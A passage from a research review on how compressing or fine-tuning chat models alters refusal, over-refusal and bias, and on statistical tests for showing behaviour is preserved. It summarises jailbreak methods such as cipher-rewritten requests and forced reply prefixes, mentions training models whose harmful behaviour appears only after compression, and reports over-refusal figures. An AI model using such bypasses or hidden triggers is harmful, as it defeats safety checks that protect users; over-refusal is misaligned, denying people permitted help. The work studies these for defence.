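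The internal changes also differ from those under quantization, which barely turned the refusal direction. Distillation in the chat format lowered the cosine similarity between the old and new directions to between 0.53 and 0.75. The plain format kept it at 0.97 or above, but Llama's attack rate on HarmBench more than doubled in that format too. After distillation, as after quantization, an intact refusal direction therefore does not establish that the model still refuses as it did before.

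Harmless training can also increase refusal. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), which studies fine-tuning on knowledge and reasoning data, reports a case in which a model's refusal of harmful prompts reached 100% while its over-refusal rose from 2.8% to 15.6%.

### Holding the data or the capability equal

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives on the same data, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B. Up to about 50,000 training tokens, jailbreaks succeeded about equally often under all six. At several hundred thousand tokens, ordinary fine-tuning left the model most vulnerable, and ORPO, which also rewards the model for preferring one reply over another, left it least vulnerable. After 800,000 tokens of school mathematics, the model trained with ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and an accuracy of 60.0%. Another method, which inserts requests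 for bad behaviour into some training prompts, gave a similar attack success rate (9.3%) and higher accuracy (73.5%).

The evidence for an effect of the training objective is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Vennemeyer and colleagues trained ORPO with unsafe replies as the ones to avoid, which gave it information about safety that ordinary fine-tuning did not receive. Averaged over all training lengths, the success rates on three of the four datasets were between 10.8% and 12.4% for every objective, with overlapping margins of error.

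The result for KL divergence matters most for restructuring, because Draye and colleagues added a KL term when they made attention sparse. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe such a term as protective, but on the mathematics data, training with it produced the highest average attack success rate of the six, 11.5% against 8.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. They gave the term a weight of 0.001, so a divergence of one nat added only 0.001 to the training loss. A stronger term might have protected refusal better, but it would also have slowed learning.

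In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should compare models at a chosen level of skill, because arbitrary training settings otherwise determine the result. They fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts after each of five passes through the data. Harmful replies generally became more common in the first one or two passes and then less common. In the two larger models, which have 8 billion parameters each, the final rate was close to the rate before fine-tuning. The researchers don't know why. A test of recovery training could therefore give different results after a short run than after a long one.

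Models with similar accuracy could differ in safety. Among the versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the most accurate ordinary one solved 68.5% of the problems and gave harmful replies to 6.9% of unsafe prompts. A version made with SafeLoRA, which keeps weight changes close to the direction that safety training originally took, solved 67.8% and gave harmful replies to 3.2%. But SafeLoRA did not reliably help, and on science questions it made Qwen3-8B both less accurate and more harmful.

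Some models appeared less safe only because they had stopped replying coherently. Models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous instructions, and the automatic judge labelled many of these letters unsafe. One version of Qwen3-4B got a harmful-reply rate of 48.7% this way. Results also depended on the test. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking whether replies are coherent before interpreting any safety score, which would be just as useful for pruned models.

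### What does a correlation of 0.99 mean?

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) report results that seem to contradict the idea that fine-tuning damages refusal. They fine-tuned three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on Dolly and measured the loss on each of 330 harmful instructions before and after training. The correlation between the two sets of losses was 0.99 when they trained a small set of added weights, and between 0.85 and 0.99 when they trained all the weights. On other kinds of text, it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. They conclude that the model's safety behaviour is still there and has only moved to a less influential region of its weights.

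The same models had lost many of their refusals. With the added weights, the share of harmful replies rose from at most 1.4% to between 21% and 26%.

A correlation ignores any change that all the examples share. If three examples have losses of 6, 8 and 10 before training and 5, 7 and 9 afterwards, the correlation is exactly 1, although every loss has fallen by a nat. It also tolerates individual changes when the losses are spread out. With a standard deviation of s across examples, and independent changes with a standard deviation of e,

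r = s / √(s² + e²)

For s = 4 and e = 0.5, this gives a correlation of 0.992. A high correlation therefore means that the examples that were hard to predict are still hard to predict. Their difficulty may have more to do with unusual words than with safety.

The loss also covers the wrong tokens, because loss on a harmful instruction measures how well the model predicts that instruction, while refusal depends on how the model begins its reply.

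Bach and colleagues provide the best evidence on this point. They developed a method that restores refusal with small, carefully chosen changes to the weights. In Qwen2.5-7B it cut harmful replies from 24.7% to 1.5%, while the correlation with the original model's losses barely changed, from 0.994 to 0.996. That correlation therefore cannot be used to distinguish the unsafe model from the repaired one.

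The loss on harmful content is also a poor guide to how often a model gives harmful replies, because making a harmful text improbable doesn't determine what the model will write instead. For Llama-3.1-8B, one alternative method raised that loss from 8.8 to 44.0, and the model still gave harmful replies to 22.0% of requests. Bach and colleagues' method raised it only to 15.5, but the rate fell to 3.0%.

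A comparison in the same paper is close to a direct test of matched loss. SaLoRA, an earlier method, fine-tunes a model while keeping its safety-related features fixed. The losses are measured on Dolly's test examples.

| Model | Version | Loss | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 2.5 | 0.0% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.1 | 21.4% |
| | SaLoRA | 1.1 | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 3.6 | 0.0% |
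| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.2 | 24.7% |
| | SaLoRA | 1.2 | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 1.9 | 1.4% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.2 | 25.5% |
| | SaLoRA | 1.2 | 8.1% |

The two fine-tuned versions of each model have the same loss to one decimal place, but one gives harmful replies 17 to 21 percentage points more often than the other. Both predict the test text far better than the original model does, so ordinary fine-tuning would pass any limit on the *increase* in loss while removing a fifth or more of the model's refusals.

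### Disrupted or erased?

If refusal is still latent in a model that has lost it, a little training should bring it back. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that training on 10 safety examples reduced the attack success rate to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had weakened refusal in two families of models. Starting each reply with words such as "I'm sorry" also restored much of the refusal, without any training. The paper concludes that harmless fine-tuning leaves the recognition of harmful intent intact but breaks its connection to the reply.

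The experiment with "I'm sorry" is weak evidence that learned refusal is still there to be reawakened, because Qi and colleagues got base models with no safety training to refuse in the same way. The ten examples are more convincing, though it would be useful to test whether the same ten also produce refusals in a model that had never learned to refuse, and how often.

Restored refusal can also be weaker than the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method of Bach and colleagues reduced harmful replies to plain requests almost to the original level. But when an attacker forced the first four tokens of the reply, attacks succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the original model and 78.4% for the model before the repair. The repair therefore restored only about half of the lost resistance to this attack. Dhoka and colleagues tested only plain prompts, so their recovered models could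 have the same hidden weakness.

### Structure, data or objective?

Of the training data, the structural change and the training objective, the data has the strongest evidence of affecting whether refusal returns. In pruned Qwen, changing only the data mixture moved the refusal rate on unsafe prompts from about 99% to 50%. Harmless data also reduced refusal in models that had not been restructured, and a handful of safety examples restored it. The structural change clearly matters at first, since pruning alone removed a large share of refusals, but it did not prevent them from returning. The effect of the objective is the least certain, because it varied between models and, in the main comparison, the objective that did best also had extra safety data.

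These results come from different models, tests and judges, so we can't tell from them how the three factors combine. For example, harmless training might remove refusals more easily from a pruned model than from an intact one. A researcher could test this by training a chat model and a pruned copy of it on the same text in the same order. Half of the runs would use only general text, and the other half would replace a small part of it with refusals and harmless answers written by the original model. The researcher would run each setup once with ordinary next-token loss and once with KL divergence from the original model, for eight combinations in total. The comparison should include only models that end up with nearly the same average loss on general text.

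Suppose the intact model and the pruned model, which has lost most of its refusals, are given the same further training. If they end at the same refusal rate, the data determine the outcome. If the pruned model still refuses less often whatever the data, the missing layers are responsible. The same design would work for sparse attention, with an ungated copy of the model as the control.

The test would need more than the 100 unsafe prompts that Dhoka and colleagues used. Near a refusal rate of 50%, the margin of error on a difference between two models is about 14 percentage points with 100 prompts and about 4 with 1,000. Running each combination with several random seeds would show how much the outcome varies by chance. The test would not require a large laboratory, since Dhoka and colleagues ran most of their Llama and Qwen experiments on laptop graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory.

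## Which other behaviours can change unseen?

A model that still refuses plain harmful requests after restructuring may have changed in other ways. It may make more mistakes about some groups of people, guess where it used to express uncertainty, or answer harmful requests in an unusual form. Researchers have tested these behaviours less often than refusal, and few of those tests considered matched loss.

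### Errors on small groups

This concern predates chat models. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, 2020) trained networks to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. They pruned some networks, removing weights during training, and trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to average out chance differences. The full networks were right 94.73% of the time, and networks with 95% of their weights removed were right 93.39% of the time. Blond women made up 14% of the training photographs and blond men only 0.85%.

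Pruning raised the rate at which the networks wrongly labelled people as blond by about 50% for men and 6% for women. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression preserves average accuracy at the expense of accuracy on rare features. The underlying rates are more mixed. The figures for pruned networks below are calculated from the published relative changes.

| Error | Men, full network | Men, pruned | Women, full network | Women, pruned |
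|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond, but labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond, but labelled not blond | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |

Total errors rose by about a quarter for both men and women, and the networks' ability to spot blond hair fell further for women than for men. The results for age fit the conclusion better. Errors rose by 36% for older people and 21% for younger people. Among men, they rose by 49% for the older group and 8% for the younger group.

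With half the weights removed, accuracy was slightly higher than before, at 94.81%, but the most common label among the 30 networks differed for 638 photographs. The networks labelled only about half of these photographs correctly, so they were already hard cases. Each network was trained from scratch, so none was a restructured copy of another.

### Stereotyped answers after pruning

In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested chat models on 12,148 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. The text accompanying each of these questions does not give enough information to answer it. For example, one item mentions a janitor and a professor and asks who did better at school, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The stereotype score is the share of answers that follow the stereotype. It would be 0 for a perfect model and about 0.33 for one that guesses among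 the three options.

They pruned three models with Wanda, using a sample of web text to choose which weights to keep. The table shows the results with half the weights removed.

| Model | Added loss (nats) | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after | Unbiased questions that became biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.034 | 0.282 | 0.519 | 41.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.243 | 0.149 | 0.144 | 7.9% |
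| Gemma-2-9B | 0.382 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 1.3% |

Mistral-7B had the smallest rise in loss and by far the largest rise in stereotyping. Its added loss was below the 0.04 nats that Draye and colleagues allowed, though they measured loss on different text.

Chance can raise the figures in the last column. Rath and Maliakkal asked every question five times, and counted it as newly biased if the original model never gave the stereotyped answer and the pruned model gave it at least once. A model with a constant 10% chance of giving the stereotyped answer would avoid it in all five attempts 59% of the time, and in 41% of those cases it would give it at least once in the next five. However, chance probably explains little of Mistral's result, because removing 10% of its weights made only 0.8% of the questions newly biased.

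Rath and Maliakkal call their result a "Smart Pruning Paradox" and suggest that Wanda keeps the weights that matter for fluent text but discards those that help a model withhold judgment. This is plausible, since Wanda's sample of web text contains few occasions for withholding judgment, but they did not test it directly. Their explanation also doesn't account for why stereotyping did not rise in Phi and Gemma at the same level of pruning.

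With 70% of the weights removed, all three models had much higher stereotype scores than the originals, but their perplexity had also risen by 63% to 657%. Gemma gave the stereotyped answer 33.2% of the time and "unknown" 33.7% of the time, as it would if it were guessing. The fivefold rise in its stereotype score is therefore better evidence that the model was broken than that it was prejudiced. Mistral's score was 0.519, which guessing can't explain.

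### Biased answers that flip both ways

Rath and Maliakkal contrast pruning with quantization, which they describe as uniform noise that sometimes changes a borderline answer. They take this account from *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), which compared 10 chat models with 50 quantized copies on 13 sets of questions. Even where the overall bias score did not change significantly, 13% to 14% of answers changed on two multiple-choice sets and 21% on a set of longer conversations. The 21% figure is less reliable than the multiple-choice figures because an automated judge labelled the conversations. On some of the sets where Hua and colleagues checked this judge, only 40% to 55% of the changes it reported were real.

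As with exam questions, the uncertain answers changed most often. Quantization changed 10% to 20% of them, but usually less than 2% of the confident ones. When Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers changed, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause of these changes.

An average can also hide opposite changes for different groups of people. Averaged over all models, the share of biased answers on BBQ fell by 1.1 points for questions about short people and rose by 1.6 points for questions about men. In the copies of Qwen2.5-14B, it fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 points for men. The pattern differed from model to model, and larger models were no steadier than small ones.

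Lowering a model's numerical precision can also make it more biased. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), 8-bit copies became biased on at most 0.9% of previously unbiased questions. A 3-bit copy of Mistral-7B became biased on 17.7%, while its perplexity rose by 10.2%, or about 0.10 nats of loss. The pruned Mistral-7B became biased on more than twice as many questions with a third of the added loss, so the kind of structural change matters as well as its effect on loss.

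Multiple-choice questions can miss changes in what a model writes freely. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) gave texts containing stereotypes to compressed models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, and counted how often they challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype. At 4 bits per weight or more, the rate stayed within 5 points of the original models' rate. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points, while scores on refusal and multiple-choice tests changed by only 3 to 8 points. Two of the heavily compressed models still wrote properly, but they endorsed the stereotypes 17 and 20 points more often than before compression.

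### Requests in an unfamiliar form

Most safety tests also use ordinary wording. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) rewrote text by replacing each letter with another under a fixed rule, so the meaning can be recovered but the result looks nothing like ordinary writing. The open models could not use such text at first. The researchers fine-tuned them on rewritten exercises, then gave each adapted model the same tasks in ordinary and rewritten form. They did not restructure any model, so their results concern how behaviour carries over to new inputs rather than the effects of compression.

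The adapted Llama3-8B gave harmful replies to 14% of HarmBench's harmful requests in ordinary form and 66% in rewritten form. It scored at least as well on rewritten knowledge, science and mathematics questions as on ordinary ones. But its training data included some rewritten harmful examples, which probably encouraged harmful replies. A version trained only on harmless examples, and tested on another set of harmful requests called AdvBench, gives a fairer comparison.

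| Llama3-8B, harmless training only | Before training, ordinary text | After training, ordinary text | After training, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 50.7% | 42.3% | 41.7% |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 84.3% | 69.7% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.7% | 67.0% | 64.3% |
| Harmful replies (AdvBench) | 0.0% | 1.7% | 40.3% |

The training reduced the model's skill somewhat everywhere, but the remaining skill carried over almost completely to rewritten text. Refusal did not carry over as well. In one run that Li and colleagues examined reply by reply, the model complied with 41% of the rewritten harmful requests, refused 10%, and gave unclear replies to the other 49%. The gap was much smaller in three-turn conversations, where harmful replies rose from 12.7% to 15.3%.

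The effect can occur without changing any weights. With only harmless rewritten examples in the prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet's rate of harmful replies rose from 0% to 28%, although its knowledge score also fell from 90% to 59%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 1% to 11%, and it kept most of its skill. With some harmful examples in the prompt, Gemini also agreed more often with a user's mistaken or one-sided view (68.7%, up from 52.0%) and gave more stereotyped answers on BBQ (15.7%, up from 2.0%).

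A simple classifier trained on Llama3-8B's internal activity for ordinary requests separated harmful from harmless ones almost perfectly in the middle layers. Given pairs of rewritten requests, the same classifier picked the harmful one about 80% of the time. When Li and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity on a rewritten request with its activity on the ordinary version, harmful replies fell from 52% to 2%. So the model could still refuse, but rewritten requests triggered refusal less strongly. Adding rewritten refusals to the training data cut harmful replies to 8.3%, with little effect on the model's skill.

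Recovery training on text without refusals could produce a similar gap. A converted model might regain its skill with very long documents or the output of software tools without regaining its caution when handling them.

### When a damaged model looks safe

Compression can also make a model incoherent, and any safety score with only two outcomes is then hard to interpret. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, pruned LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They gave it harmful text and images, and a second model sorted the replies into coherent refusals, coherent harmful replies and incoherent output. The last column, calculated from the other three, excludes incoherent replies.

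| Weights removed | Refusal | Compliance | Incoherent | Refusals among coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 61.6% | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 62.3% | 2.1% | 36.4% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 64.4% | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 22.0% | 28.2% |

Compliance with harmful requests fell by 8 points between 30% and 50% pruning because more than a fifth of the model's output no longer made sense. At 50%, the model refused less often than at any other level, but counting only harmful replies would make it look safer.

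The sharp transition that Elluru and colleagues describe between 30% and 50% pruning is mainly a loss of coherence. Among coherent replies, refusals declined fairly steadily, by about 5 points over this range and 6 points over the range before it. They did not test 40%, so their results don't show whether the incoherence set in suddenly or gradually. They tested refusal in only one model, which complied with most harmful requests even before pruning. Rounding the same model to 4 bits left a refusal rate of 33.9%, with only 1.9% of output incoherent.

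Other tests have the same weakness. *UniComp* (2026) reports that some pruned models scored better on a test that tries to force them to prefer one social group over another, probably because they had become worse at following instructions. Ferrara's most compressed copies of Qwen3.6-27B mostly repeated the prompt, and a model that does this neither endorses nor rebuts stereotypes.

Abrupt changes make it risky to extrapolate from mild to severe compression. Gemma's stereotype score did not change until somewhere between 50% and 70% pruning, and Ferrara's rebuttal rates held steady until somewhere below 4 bits. But in Gemma, as in LLaVA, the abrupt change came with damage that is easy to notice. The change in Mistral-7B at 50% pruning is more worrying for loss matching, because the model's predictions had barely got worse.

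### Do behaviours fail in a fixed order?

If every kind of compression damaged behaviours in the same order, engineers could predict which would go first and watch those. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, found such an order for short answers. They damaged eight chat models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise or deleting layers, and three were common methods of pruning and quantization. They describe the share of its original ability that a model keeps on a task, after correcting for guessing, as

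share kept ≈ exp(−n h)

where h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for all tasks, and n is the fragility of the task. At h = 0.2, a task with n = 0.5 keeps 90% of its score and a task with n = 2 keeps 67%. At h = 0.7 they keep 70% and 25%. More damage lowers both scores, but the second task always loses more.

Within a model, the tasks that were most fragile under random damage also tended to be the most fragile under compression, with a median correlation of 0.875 between the two rankings. Four short tests of a compressed model were enough to estimate h, and the formula then predicted the model's accuracy on twelve other tasks with a typical error of 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 points when assuming that all tasks decline equally. Tasks failed early if the original model only narrowly preferred the right answer. Models also lost the ability to write an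 answer before the ability to choose one from a list, which may partly explain why scores on Ferrara's multiple-choice tests changed so little.

These results count against the idea that compression damages behaviour unpredictably, but none of the 20 tasks measured safety behaviours such as refusal, jailbreak resistance or bias. Sixteen covered arithmetic, capital cities, copying, looking up codes, and questions on science, general knowledge and common sense. The other four, which had longer answers, tested reasoning, code, instruction following and function calling.

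There are reasons to doubt that the formula extends to refusals. It only allows a score to decline towards chance, whereas quantization made one of Kaya's models more compliant and another less so. Most replies to harmful requests are long, and the longer tasks kept their place in the order in only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model. With GPTQ, the order of tasks in one model barely correlated with the order in another (the median correlation was 0.095). The order was also less clear under mild compression, where a matched loss is most likely. Still, refusals with a narrow margin seem to fail first, as the theory predicts, and it would be easy to test the formula on refusal by adding it to the list of tasks.

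Wang and Bagci also disagree with an earlier study, *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026), about whether compression removes rare knowledge first. That study applied 11 compression methods to three chat models and sorted facts by the popularity of the person or thing each fact is about. Mild compression preserved popular and obscure facts roughly equally well, and stronger compression often caused a relatively larger loss of popular ones. Wang and Bagci tested only facts that the original model knew, which makes theirs the better test of forgetting, and counted how often each *answer* occurs in a large open corpus. The rare answers disappeared first. For capital cities, the loss depended on how common the capital's name is, and the country's popularity made no consistent difference.

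In both studies, a compressed model's confidence gave little indication of its mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that models often remained confident in answers that compression had made wrong, and Wang and Bagci found that confidence fell more slowly than accuracy.

### What the usual checks would register

These changes were all accidental, but a developer can also train a model so that harmful behaviour appears only after someone compresses it. In the table, "common benchmarks" are tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

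| Behaviour | Would average loss register a change? | Would common benchmarks? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and over-refusal | Not reliably | No | Strong that they can change in small quantized models; weak on how often |
| Errors on small groups | Barely, if the group is rare in the text | Only with separate results for each group | Good for image classifiers, but mixed on which groups suffer |
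| Stereotyped answers | Not reliably | No | Strong that single answers flip; a large overall shift at nearly equal loss in one of three pruned models |
| Rebutting stereotypes in free writing | Unknown | Unknown; multiple-choice bias tests mostly missed it | Moderate, from three models, and only below 4 bits |
| Refusing requests in an unfamiliar form | No, if the text lacks that form | No, since skill can carry over without refusal | Strong for unchanged structures; none for restructured models |
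| Refusing harmful pictures | Unknown | Probably at 50% pruning, less surely at 30% | Weak, from one model |
| Recalling rare facts | Barely | Partly | Good for short answers, with one study disagreeing |
| Doubt about wrong answers | Partly, if the text contains the facts in question | Not if they report only accuracy | Moderate, from two studies |

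## How can one test or enforce that behaviour is preserved?

Average loss and common benchmarks can miss changes in refusal, bias and doubt, so anyone who claims that a restructured model kept these behaviours has to measure them. Measuring them takes little effort compared with the restructuring. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a change and how much change is acceptable.

### A paired test

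The first step is to write down the behaviours to test, the prompts to use and the acceptable change in each behaviour before running either model. An engineer might allow compliance with harmful requests to rise by at most 2 percentage points and over-refusal by at most 3. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the results can pick prompts and limits that let the model pass. The limits should also take the reference model's rates into account, because a rise of 2 points is small for a model that complies with 30% of harmful requests but triples the rate of one that complies with 1%.

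Both models then answer the same prompts with the same chat format, length limit and sampling settings, which should match those people will use. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that fine-tuned Llama models had higher average harmfulness scores at a temperature of 0.7 than when they always picked the most probable token, but found no clear difference for Mistral models.

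The engineer also runs the same test on a third model, a *null variant* that should behave like the reference model. Kaya's 8-bit copies served this purpose, and the original weights run on different hardware would also work. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on 25,282 benchmark questions with the same command, and 1.3% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Changing the software or the number or type of graphics cards raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. The answers change because rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. If the null variant shows a clear shift in one direction, the engineer should look for a fault in the test before blaming the restructuring.

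Next comes the count. Suppose 400 harmful requests give these results:

| | Restructured model refuses | Restructured model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model refuses | 250 | 30 |
| Reference model complies | 10 | 110 |

Thirty decisions changed towards compliance and 10 away from it, so compliance rose by 20 requests, or 5 points, from 30% to 35%. The statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1947 that only the cases where the two sides disagree can show whether their rates differ. If restructuring had no preferred direction, each of the 40 changes would be like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test asks how often 40 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10:

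p = 2 × P(at least 30 heads in 40 tosses) = 0.002

A test that treated the two paired sets of replies as independent samples would give p = 0.13, and the engineer would probably dismiss the shift.

The direction of the changes matters more than their number. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments, two 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same share of flipped answers, 8.7% and 9.0%. Gains and losses cancelled in the first version, but in the second, losses outnumbered gains by about 200, accuracy fell by 0.8 points, and the test gave p = 0.00002. Their test looks only for losses, which makes it more sensitive to them. For refusal, a two-sided test is safer because it can also detect that a model has started to refuse more.

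Pooling all the prompts can hide a problem in one category. A third version of the same model lost 0.1 points overall, which was not significant (p = 0.21), but a test on the task with the clearest drop gave p = 0.014. The second test adjusts for the number of tasks, as any test of the worst category must. Without that adjustment, twenty separate tests at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average.

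Kübler and colleagues also suggest testing fewer questions. They ran the original model ten times with slight randomness on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions included 86% and 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. A refusal test could similarly concentrate on requests that the reference model refuses only some of the time. It should still include some that the model always refuses, or it could not detect a restructured model that no longer refuses them.

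### Over-refusal, coherence and the judge

Harmful requests cannot reveal over-refusal, so the test also needs harmless prompts, including some that sound alarming. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) removed about 3% of Mistral-7B's weights, choosing those most active in harmful replies. Harmful replies fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and a general quality score dropped from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. For comparison, they tested circuit breaking, which eliminated harmful replies and raised the quality score to 8.16. However, the model then refused every harmless request in the over-refusal test, a failure that neither the harm score nor the quality score would have revealed.

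The grading also needs a third label, "incoherent", for the reasons that pruned LLaVA illustrated. Incoherent text can lower other safety scores too, such as toxicity. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) found that replies became less toxic under heavy pruning, but they warn that the text may just have become flatter and less coherent.

An automatic judge usually assigns the labels, and its mistakes distort the result. If the judge catches a share s of harmful replies and correctly clears a share t of harmless ones, then

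measured rate = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1) × true rate

With s = 0.80 and t = 0.95, the measured difference between two models is 0.75 times the true one, so a true rise of 8 points is measured as 6. This assumes the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both models. If one model writes longer refusals or breaks off more often, the judge's errors can create a false difference or hide a real one.

People therefore need to label some replies without knowing which model wrote them. In the example above, they could check all 40 changed pairs, which is only 80 replies. They should also check a random sample of the 360 pairs the judge marked unchanged, since it may have missed some changes.

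### From "no significant difference" to equivalence

Suppose a smaller test uses 50 requests, and 4 decisions change towards compliance and 1 changes away from it. The exact test gives p = 0.38. This doesn't show that restructuring preserved refusal, because compliance rose by 6 points and the sample was too small to determine whether the rise was due to chance. Almost any model will pass a small enough test. Kübler and colleagues similarly warn that a model that passes their test may still be slightly worse.

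An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim of sameness. The engineer chooses a margin m and tries to rule out two possibilities, that compliance rose by m or more and that it fell by m or more. Ruling out both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the 90% interval for the shift lies entirely between −m and +m. For b changes in one direction and c in the other among N prompts, the interval is approximately

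(b − c)/N ± 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

The table applies a 2-point margin to several results. The row for Kaya's 8-bit copy uses the counts calculated earlier from the published rates; the other numbers are invented.

| Prompts | Towards compliance | Away | Shift (points) | McNemar p | 90% interval | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 1 | +6.0 | 0.38 | −1.2 to +13.2 | Not shown |
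| 400 | 30 | 10 | +5.0 | 0.002 | +2.4 to +7.6 | No |
| 400 | 10 | 8 | +0.5 | 0.81 | −1.2 to +2.2 | Not shown |
| 562 (Kaya, 8-bit Qwen2.5-3B) | 29 | 25 | +0.7 | 0.68 | −1.4 to +2.9 | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 50 | 40 | +0.5 | 0.34 | −0.3 to +1.3 | Yes |
| 20,000 | 1,100 | 900 | +1.0 | below 0.0001 | +0.6 to +1.4 | Yes |

In the last row, the difference between the models is statistically significant, but they still count as equivalent because the difference is smaller than the limit the engineer had decided to accept. Kaya's 8-bit copy changed very little, but 562 prompts are too few to establish equivalence within 2 points.

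If two models have the same true rate but differ on a share f of decisions, an equivalence test with margin m needs roughly 8.6 × f / m² prompts to have an 80% chance of passing. If 10% of decisions change, that is about 2,100 prompts for a margin of 2 percentage points and 8,600 for a margin of 1. Most refusal studies so far used a few hundred prompts, so a finding of "no significant shift" in one of them is weak evidence of equivalence.

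Passing means only that the rates are close, since single decisions can still change in both directions.

### Failures too rare to appear in the test

When a model refuses every one of 300 harmful requests, its true failure rate may still be about 1%. If the rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.00994

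If a model passes every trial in a test, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of independent trials. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. Rewording ten requests thirty times each does not give 300 independent trials. Even 300 independent requests can miss a large difference between two models. If restructuring raises the failure rate tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the restructured model will still pass all 300 requests 74% of the time.

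Even a single request can produce rare failures, because most chat models pick tokens at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five chat models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When it instead picked tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. For OLMo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. With so many replies per request, even rare mistakes by the judge that labels replies as harmful can inflate the results. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would by itself mark about 63% of requests as having a harmful reply. OLMo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than that, at least on OLMo's replies.

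Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities with *importance sampling*. They build an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal states away from refusal, and sample replies from that. Each harmful reply then counts in proportion to how likely the real model was to write it:

estimate = (1/k) Σ [p(reply) / q(reply)] × harmful(reply)

Here k is the number of sampled replies, p is the probability the real model gives a reply, q is the probability the unsafe version gives it, and the last factor is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. If a harmful reply has probability 0.0001 in the real model and 0.2 in the unsafe version, about 100 of 500 replies sampled from the unsafe version will be harmful. Each has weight 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. A sample of 500 replies from the real model would usually contain no harmful ones.

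In experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. One refinement generates only the first few tokens with the unsafe version and the rest with the real model, which works well if harm depends on how the reply begins.

The method could suit a paired comparison of two models, because the same sampled replies can be weighted once by the reference model's probabilities and once by the restructured model's. The estimate would usually be too low if the restructured model had developed a kind of harmful reply that the unsafe version almost never writes. The method also requires access to the weights.

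The probability of a rare harmful reply depends heavily on how the request is worded. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply at about one in a million. The worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%. A test with one wording per request can therefore miss a large change in behaviour.

### Estimating and forecasting rare behaviour

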